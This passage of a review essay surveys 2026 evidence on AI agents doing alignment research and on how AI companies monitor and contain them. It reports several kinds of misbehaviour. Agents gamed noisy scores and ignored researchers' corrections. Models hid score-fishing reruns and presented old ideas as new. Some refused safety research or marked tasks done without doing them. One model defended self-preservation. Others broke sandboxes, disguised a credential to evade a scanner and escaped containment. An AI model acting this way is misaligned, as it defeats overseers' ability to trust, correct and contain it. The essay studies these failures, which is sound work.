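In further runs, twelve agents worked for a week on an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. They tried to fix ten faults at once. Each agent had eight GPUs, so each run could use up to 16,128 GPU-hours, compared with half a GPU-hour for each method in the main study.

The best acceptable methods scored 21.6% and 38.7% on a combined measure of how much of the gap they closed. The agents also found methods with higher scores. Chen and colleagues rejected one that scored 48% on the smaller model because the model had begun refusing more harmless requests. Such refusals were a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections on that model.

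In the last test, which comes closest to what Leike's plan describes, Claude Sonnet 5 helped align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

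That result is impressive for so little data, but several things favoured the agent. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its target, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of ability. The target had already received some training with alignment-related data. The agent also worked directly towards a good score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%.

Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But the solution is a fix for ten measured faults, while the production procedure has to deal with many more, such as political bias. Chen and colleagues are more careful and say the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

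### Permissions and checks compared

| | April 2026 | August 2026, main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level | 4 | 4 |
| What people set | Problem, score, vague starting directions | Faults, benchmarks, rules |
| What agents chose | Ideas, experiments, order of work | Ideas, training data, training method |
| Model in training | 4 billion weights | 2 to 7 billion weights |
| Limit on each training run | Not stated | About 30 minutes on one GPU |
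| Web access | Not stated | Yes |
| Approval before training | None described | Claude monitors |
| Scoring | Unlimited submissions of answers | Separate program scores the trained model |
| Further tests | New maths and coding tasks | Hidden benchmarks, audits, larger models |
| Search for cheating | Team disqualified entries | Claude reviewed every record |

The agents may not have needed web access. When Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy work without it, but with a literature survey prepared in advance, the agents did no worse. When the agents could not read one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so neither effect is certain. Even so, a team that wanted to limit its agents' reach could try removing web access first.

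### Do the results favour autonomy?

Two findings bear on whether people should leave more decisions to the agents. In the first, from April, agents that had to follow a fixed workflow, from proposing ideas through planning and coding to full training, did worse than agents with no workflow. Wen and colleagues explain that the fixed steps led agents to start a full training run before they had checked whether an idea made sense. Agents with more freedom would first run a quick test that used little compute.

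Anthropic says that too much structure hurt the agents' progress "badly". The technical report presents this finding more cautiously because it comes from development logs and the authors had not validated it at full scale. The August agents followed a fixed cycle of proposal, approval, training and scoring, and they improved the scores for all ten faults. They were free to choose what to do within each step, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but the August result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that structure is harmful.

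Another result in the same logs is more relevant to answer-only designs. The April team had Claude produce many specific ideas in advance, and the agents then did much worse than when they came up with ideas as they went along. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing power they could have redirected after an early bad result. This is evidence against asking an AI for a research plan and carrying it out unchanged. But an answer-only system could see each result before proposing the next experiment, as Scientist AI would.

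The second finding is that human ideas did not help. Chen and colleagues gave the automated researchers a human researcher's idea to develop in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams that started with no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones, with seven runs of each kind. Starting with five ideas made the search more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams given no ideas scored slightly higher, but by less than the uncertainty in the results.

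This seems to contradict the April result, in which starting directions helped a lot. But the April directions were vague and may have helped mainly by getting the agents to try different ideas. The unguided agents in August had also read a survey of the literature, which gave them many human ideas to work with. The August result suggests that a researcher's opening idea adds little on problems with a clear score. It doesn't address whether the AI or a person should run the experiments, because both August groups ran their own.

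By a rough estimate, an answer-only version of the August study would take nearly four working weeks instead of two days, and cost $22,500 in labor instead of $960 for the agents. This assumes that an AI proposed the same 150 methods and wrote the code, which goes slightly beyond level 0, and that a person spent an hour on each method reading the proposal, starting the training and reporting the result. The person would earn the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, while the five agents worked for 48 hours at $4 an hour each. The training would cost about the same either way.

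The person could also stop early. In the August runs, the agents typically reached about four-fifths of their final score in the first quarter of the work, and a person would need about a week to do that much at this rate. Letting the AI act on these problems therefore saves a lot of time and money, but nothing in either study suggests that a patient team with an answer-only system would fail to find similar methods.

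### Research without a score

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, making particular systems more aligned, and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. The April agents ran experiments, and the August agents also worked on making particular systems more aligned. In both studies, people had done the conceptual work before the agents started, by choosing the problem and the scores. The results therefore can't show whether Bowkis and colleagues are right to warn about tasks that people judge badly.

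Neither study tested agents that were determined to deceive. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might manipulate the evaluation or tamper with the scoring. They also did not check whether the fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models normally go through.

Anthropic hopes that automated research will eventually help with fuzzier problems. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in many fields, developers could use it to train agents to answer fuzzy questions, such as whether a research project is well planned. But nobody has correct labels for research plans, so people would have to decide whether the agents' judgement had improved.

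## Independent tests of agents doing open-ended research

Anthropic's agents always had a score to improve. Plans at levels 4 and 5 also depend on agents that can do research without a score, which requires judging whether an idea has really failed, whether the evidence is good enough and when to start again. Several outside groups tested agents on this kind of research in 2026, and the agents mostly did badly.

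### Two questions with unpublished answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in their training data or found them online. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the agent's version as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

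One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. This is close to alignment research, and two of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. The other question was ordinary machine learning and required a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs, the open web and full control of a cloud computer. It could start other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. People stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This setup is level 4, with the original authors judging the evidence at the end.

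The agents handled the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their coauthors for forecasts beforehand. Of the eleven who forecast whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, nine expected they would. The coauthors also gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Both papers fell well short of that, with the personas paper scoring 2 and the detector paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

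### Why the authors rejected both papers

The agents started with reasonable ideas, which both sets of authors said resembled their own early approaches, but dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

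Some invented numbers show how weak the inference is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of six ideas works, and that a small test recognises a working idea only 30% of the time. If all six fail, the chance that one of them works is still

0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%

If the tests detected a working idea 90% of the time, the figure would fall to 9%. An agent with 100 spare hours would have had time to run better tests.

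An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper rejected every draft from both agents over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

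Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well as the AI reviewer. The AI reviewer was also too generous, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. These results therefore don't show that AI can already check research it can't yet do, an ability that would greatly help scalable oversight.

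The human check at level 4 worked here because the authors easily saw what was wrong. But they had spent months on the exact question they were judging. A company that gives an agent a new alignment problem won't have reviewers with that experience.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had made no progress, which may have pushed them towards grand negative claims. A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, made most of the same mistakes. It did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly before it began testing a candidate solution at scale.

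### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval combines an open-ended search with a score. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a sandbox without internet access. People set the goal and the budget, and the agent did everything else, so this is also level 4.

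GPT-5.6 Sol's method gave 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. It gave 15% when compared at similar running times and without the gains Epoch AI ruled out of scope, apparently by reusing older methods that Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues didn't test it. If Epoch AI used the limited version, the result may understate what Anthropic's own staff can get from the model.

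The models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also presented old ideas as new. Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was cheating or confusion, but either way a person has to check everything, which uses up much of the time the automation was supposed to save.

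Sol had behaved differently in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. They found no significant gaming of the results in their main runs. One plausible explanation is that Epoch AI's agents had a benchmark score to beat, while the other agents had to satisfy referees. If so, a company can't assume that a research agent will be as honest on one kind of task as it was on another.

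Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account of the work never mentioned SDPO, although the model had searched the code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of the models matched the original score.

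That complicates the finding that agents can do all the engineering. They can get an experiment to run, but making a method work also requires finding out why the first attempts gave poor results and deciding whether to fix the implementation or abandon the idea. A plan in which people supply the ideas and agents carry them out would have this problem too.

### Alignment runs that people struggled to read

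Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has studied automated runs on alignment questions. In each run, four to six Claude agents receive a task and a description of how their work will be scored. They submit findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and can read one another's work on a leaderboard. A typical run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions.

The researchers interpret the agents' behavior mainly through "check-ins", in which they copy an agent's conversation partway through the run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without the competition. Another model rates how well the answers and the agent's actions match what the researchers wanted. An agent could lie, so a check-in that reveals no problem proves little, but the agents were often surprisingly frank.

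In the first case study, agents had to teach a model invented groups of associated items, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could supply the missing items when given a few. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who was very familiar with the task, thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed two problems the researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a rival, and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row to benefit from noise in the score.

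The second task was to plant a backdoor in a model that would survive later fine-tuning. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, which nobody had intended. They then built harder tests and found a method that held up on them. This was the most successful of the three runs. The team thinks the agents pursued the actual goal of the task because they could not raise their score any further. A second run went much the same way, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but it used the same task and the same flawed score.

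The third run had no clear measure of success. Agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety were spreading to the people who study it, and AI judges graded the drafts. The agents soon noticed that the judges were inconsistent, giving identical text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. They began resubmitting the same post, hoping for a higher score, and after about 150 submissions the content had hardly changed. The researchers told them to try something new, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The original instruction to maximise the score seems to have outweighed these later interventions.

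That is a serious problem for any plan that relies on people steering agents mid-run. The task may have made it worse, since telling the agents what to conclude could have suggested that honest research wasn't the goal.

When the team repeated the third task, the researcher dismissed the whole run, but the check-ins found stretches of real work. People therefore both overrated and underrated these runs. The agents' writing made the runs harder to judge because it drifted into private shorthand as a run went on. One late submission title included the phrase "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". Anthropic requires people to inspect its agents' methods as well as their results. With a couple of hundred submissions a day written like that, they would probably have to rely on another AI's summary to keep up.

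### When the researcher refuses

All of these agents at least attempted the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research, and found that some wouldn't do the research at all. Each model acted as a coding assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the user and made up the output of the assistant's tools. The tasks included producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and choosing monitors to watch a model's activity. Each task gave the assistant chances to do the job badly on purpose.

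An AI grader flagged a few cases as sabotage. Human reviewers judged every case in a sample of these to be a false alarm, mostly because the model had given a sensible reason for its choice. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that sabotaged only when it saw no sign of a test would have passed. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason first.

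Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused safety tasks, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 rarely did. In some cases, the model objected to the research itself, for example on the grounds that a model's self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping. In others, it objected to helping train itself or to changing production systems without human approval. The purpose of the research affected refusals much more than whether the model was working on itself or another model.

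The test probably exaggerated the problem somewhat, because the model playing the user sometimes made harmless tasks sound sinister. But Souly and colleagues also ran into refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text describing their test scenarios. In another project, it refused until a researcher wrote a page explaining why the work mattered, and the early version of Opus 4.5 still refused after reading that page.

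An open refusal is much better than hidden sabotage because the company knows the work hasn't been done. But when the models worked without a user, they often marked tasks as complete without attempting them. A person who had assigned one task would notice, but in a programme running thousands, somebody would have to check for missing work as well as bad work.

Refusals also limit how much automation can help. If, hypothetically, agents refused a third of alignment tasks and people had to do those instead, output could at most triple. Because the models refused safety work more often than ordinary AI research, the same agents would speed up capabilities more. A developer could train the models to refuse less, but not all of their reluctance is a fault. In some cases the model offered recommendations and left the action to people, which returns it to level 0. When a model won't help train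 itself without human approval, its refusal provides a safeguard that several of the plans leave vague. Training the model to be more compliant might remove that safeguard along with the unhelpful objections.

### Alignment, AI research and the age of the results

Only some of this evidence is about alignment.

| Test | Subject | Permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | One question close to alignment, one general | Level 4, open web | Authors rejected both papers |
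| Epoch AI | AI research in general | Level 4, no internet | 15% of the human method's gain from GPT-5.6 Sol, none from Fable 5 |
| Arcadia Impact | Alignment and AI safety | Level 4 | One useful result, one run with some gaming, one failure |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mostly alignment | Assigned tasks in a simulation | No confirmed sabotage, frequent refusals from two models |

The general tests still matter, because an agent that drops good ideas too early will do so in alignment research as well. If anything, they probably overstate how well agents would do there, because SDPO either raises a score or doesn't, and much of alignment research has no comparable score.

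All four studies are also becoming dated. The UK AI Security Institute tested models from 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already includes a newer alignment evaluation by the institute. Kirgis and colleagues described agents that don't learn from failure, and supported this with a finding that leading models couldn't improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even when they kept notes. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* has since reported that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models improve substantially within ten attempts. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that, on a scored task of speeding up a training script, people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, the model used in Anthropic's April study.

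Progress has been slower on tests of less structured work. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents had 12 hours and had to design their own experiments and measures of success, and all five models fell short of the target. Epoch AI has also been testing models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

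## What AI companies let research agents do internally

AI companies already give their models much of the work an employee would do. Most public information about this comes from the companies, which decide what to disclose. In 2026 they also showed outside reviewers some internal evidence. The most active reviewer was METR, which evaluates AI models.

### What Claude does at Anthropic

In his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, Leike listed the research work Claude had taken on over the previous year. People wrote most of the research code by hand at the start of 2025, but Claude was writing almost all of it by the end of the year. Claude could handle standard workflows mostly on its own, including evaluations, sampling (collecting a model's replies to a set of prompts) and supervised fine-tuning (training a model on example replies). It ran the automated audits that look for misbehaviour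 and did most of the transcript reading. Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 onwards had also passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview.

Fine-tuning is a training run, so Claude was working at level 3. Leike doesn't say how large the runs were or whether a person approved each one. The interview tested only Claude's answers, and passing it did not give Claude permission to run the experiments it suggested.

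A transcript records what a model did during a test, and researchers often have to read it to find out that a good score is misleading. If Claude reads 1,000 transcripts and passes 20 worrying ones to a researcher, the researcher may judge those 20 very well and still know nothing about the other 980. Leike's plan relies on people reading and understanding the AI's work, but Claude was already doing most of the reading.

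In studies Anthropic published later in 2026, agents chose their own experiments. People probably direct everyday work more closely. Anthropic estimates that Claude sessions spend most of their time waiting for people, which suggests that people still decide what happens next.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the dangers of this internal work. The company considers known misalignment, or misalignment that appears only in some situations, less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through its own. Internal agents can work much closer to the model weights and to the training of later models. Anthropic's safeguards include sandboxes, classifiers that block risky actions, reviews of code changes, and a review before a new model is used internally. It also monitors some activity after the fact, which can limit the damage but can't prevent the first harmful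 step.

Anthropic had Claude review the misalignment assessment in that report. Commenting on an assessment gives an agent much less control than deciding its conclusion, but it is a step toward agents taking over safety assessments, which Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also disclosed a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. One case isn't a policy, but it doesn't fit well with Bowman's 2024 expectation that Anthropic would withhold full access to its code and infrastructure.

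### A persistent model at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had limited use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model came up with a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. This is level 4 work because the model developed and tested its own training method.

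OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in it and then posted. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already used the method. One of them was Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing in the contest.

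In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential to reach other systems' private solutions. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program ran. A check on each action on its own could easily have missed this.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

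### The pauses and the new rules

In a more serious incident in July, OpenAI's models got past the controls that should have kept them offline during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that should have been isolated from one another left messages in a shared software service, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

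OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. It extended the monitoring, which it estimated used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

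The new controls did not stop a research model from using DNS to reach an outside chatbot on September 20. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until October 1. The pause also covered running those models with tools, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported. OpenAI abandoned that research model's training run and planned to start a new one.

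Pauses like these are a problem for any plan that relies on AI to do alignment research. If a company's best research agents are also its most capable models, a pause takes them away just when the company has found a new alignment problem to study. The company could continue with weaker models or resume some work early. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first.

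OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's current rules. A model goes through three stages: research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. Before it moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

During the research stage, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, inside three layers of isolation. It says it does this because it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It adds that training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually, and that research sometimes uses far larger groups of agents than ordinary products do. In one mathematics project, it ran 10,000 agents at once.

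A central system can also stop the models' output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a halt within 35 seconds, even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. In September, staff had taken hours to stop the run.

The 35 seconds begin only once somebody decides to stop the job. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, monitoring should produce an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If it looks like a critical security breach, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule that out before they should pause the work. An agent could therefore run for an hour after detection before anyone decides to stop it. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which is the failure seen in September.

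### Offline models and online assistants

The ban on live internet access applies to models in training, but staff also use models as research assistants. In the sycophancy project, for instance, the agent running the experiment could search the web while the small model being trained to disagree with users stayed offline.

At OpenAI, a model that has passed the review for staff use can reach the internet, Slack, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this access a major change in risk. The company tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around security limits and how easy it is to monitor. Staff who use its coding agent must by default use a tool that flags potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

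These rules mostly limit what agents can access. They don't specify which research decisions an agent may make, so they could apply equally to a level 2 assistant and to one that chose its own experiments.

AI also does much of the checking. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated stages before people respond: detectors look at a model's internal activity, a second model reviews what it did, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company had its strongest models attack its containment, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. The company expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. This is close to Hobbhahn's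 proposal to start with routine safety work.

### Google DeepMind's possible insiders

In its June 2026 plan, Google DeepMind treats the agents in its research organisation as possible rogue insiders (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*). Such a plan makes sense only if the agents have some of an insider's access to tools and data. The company wants to guard against agents that copy out model weights, set up hidden deployments or quietly degrade safety research. A system that only answers questions could still degrade safety research by giving bad advice. Shah, who leads the safety team, says an agent could sabotage work through persuasion, by presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws.

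The clearest evidence of what the agents do comes from a prototype monitor that has analysed about a million coding tasks. This puts the practice at level 2. Most of the behaviour the monitor flagged came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it.

DeepMind's 2025 paper favoured tools with a fixed set of resources. Four Flynn, DeepMind's vice president of security, now describes agents that may move between many kinds of work, with permissions that change from one task to the next. An agent might be able to open a database for one task and lose that access minutes later. This could keep its access narrow at any moment, but it is looser than giving a tool one job, because the monitoring system has to track what each task requires. Flynn said a significant part of the plan was already in place.

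### What outside reviewers concluded

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) looked more closely at Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

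The absence of a disaster so far is a weak basis for giving agents more freedom. If a model has caused no disaster because it isn't capable enough, a more capable one could be dangerous with the same permissions.

Anthropic's models may already have been approaching that point. In a February report, which METR (2026) also reviewed, the company rated the risk from automated AI research as very low for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. By August, it had raised the rating to low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August rating but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

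The reviews drew on very different amounts of evidence. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. For the November work, METR saw extensive internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Readers can therefore see little of the evidence behind METR's verdict on the risk.

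METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since given outsiders more access. Six METR staff can now use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team can, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR, would begin assessments from inside the company.

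### Practice compared with the plans

| Company | Highest level in everyday work | Highest level in studies or tests | Where practice goes beyond a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | Well beyond the 2023 idea of models that assist |
| OpenAI | 2, or 3 if tasks include training | 4 | Staff's agents have internet access |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Not stated | Access may change with each task |

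The level of autonomy OpenAI gives research agents in everyday use follows from its definition of an AI research intern. In its own tests, OpenAI has given agents more autonomy than that definition describes, but less than its goal for 2028.

Anthropic's practice matches its 2026 statements, which permit agents to choose experiments. But the company published those statements together with the experiments, so they describe permissions it had already granted. Anyone relying on the 2023 statement would not have known that agents were about to get those permissions.

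When OpenAI published its 2022 plan, it thought alignment research did not require unrestricted internet access. Its staff can now use agents that go online under monitoring, but its rules for models in training have become stricter than anything in that plan.

The table records only what the companies permit. OpenAI's speedrun model had permission to train a small model and report on Slack, but it broke out of its sandbox and got onto GitHub. The written permissions were a poor guide to what that agent could do, because they depended on the sandbox to contain it.
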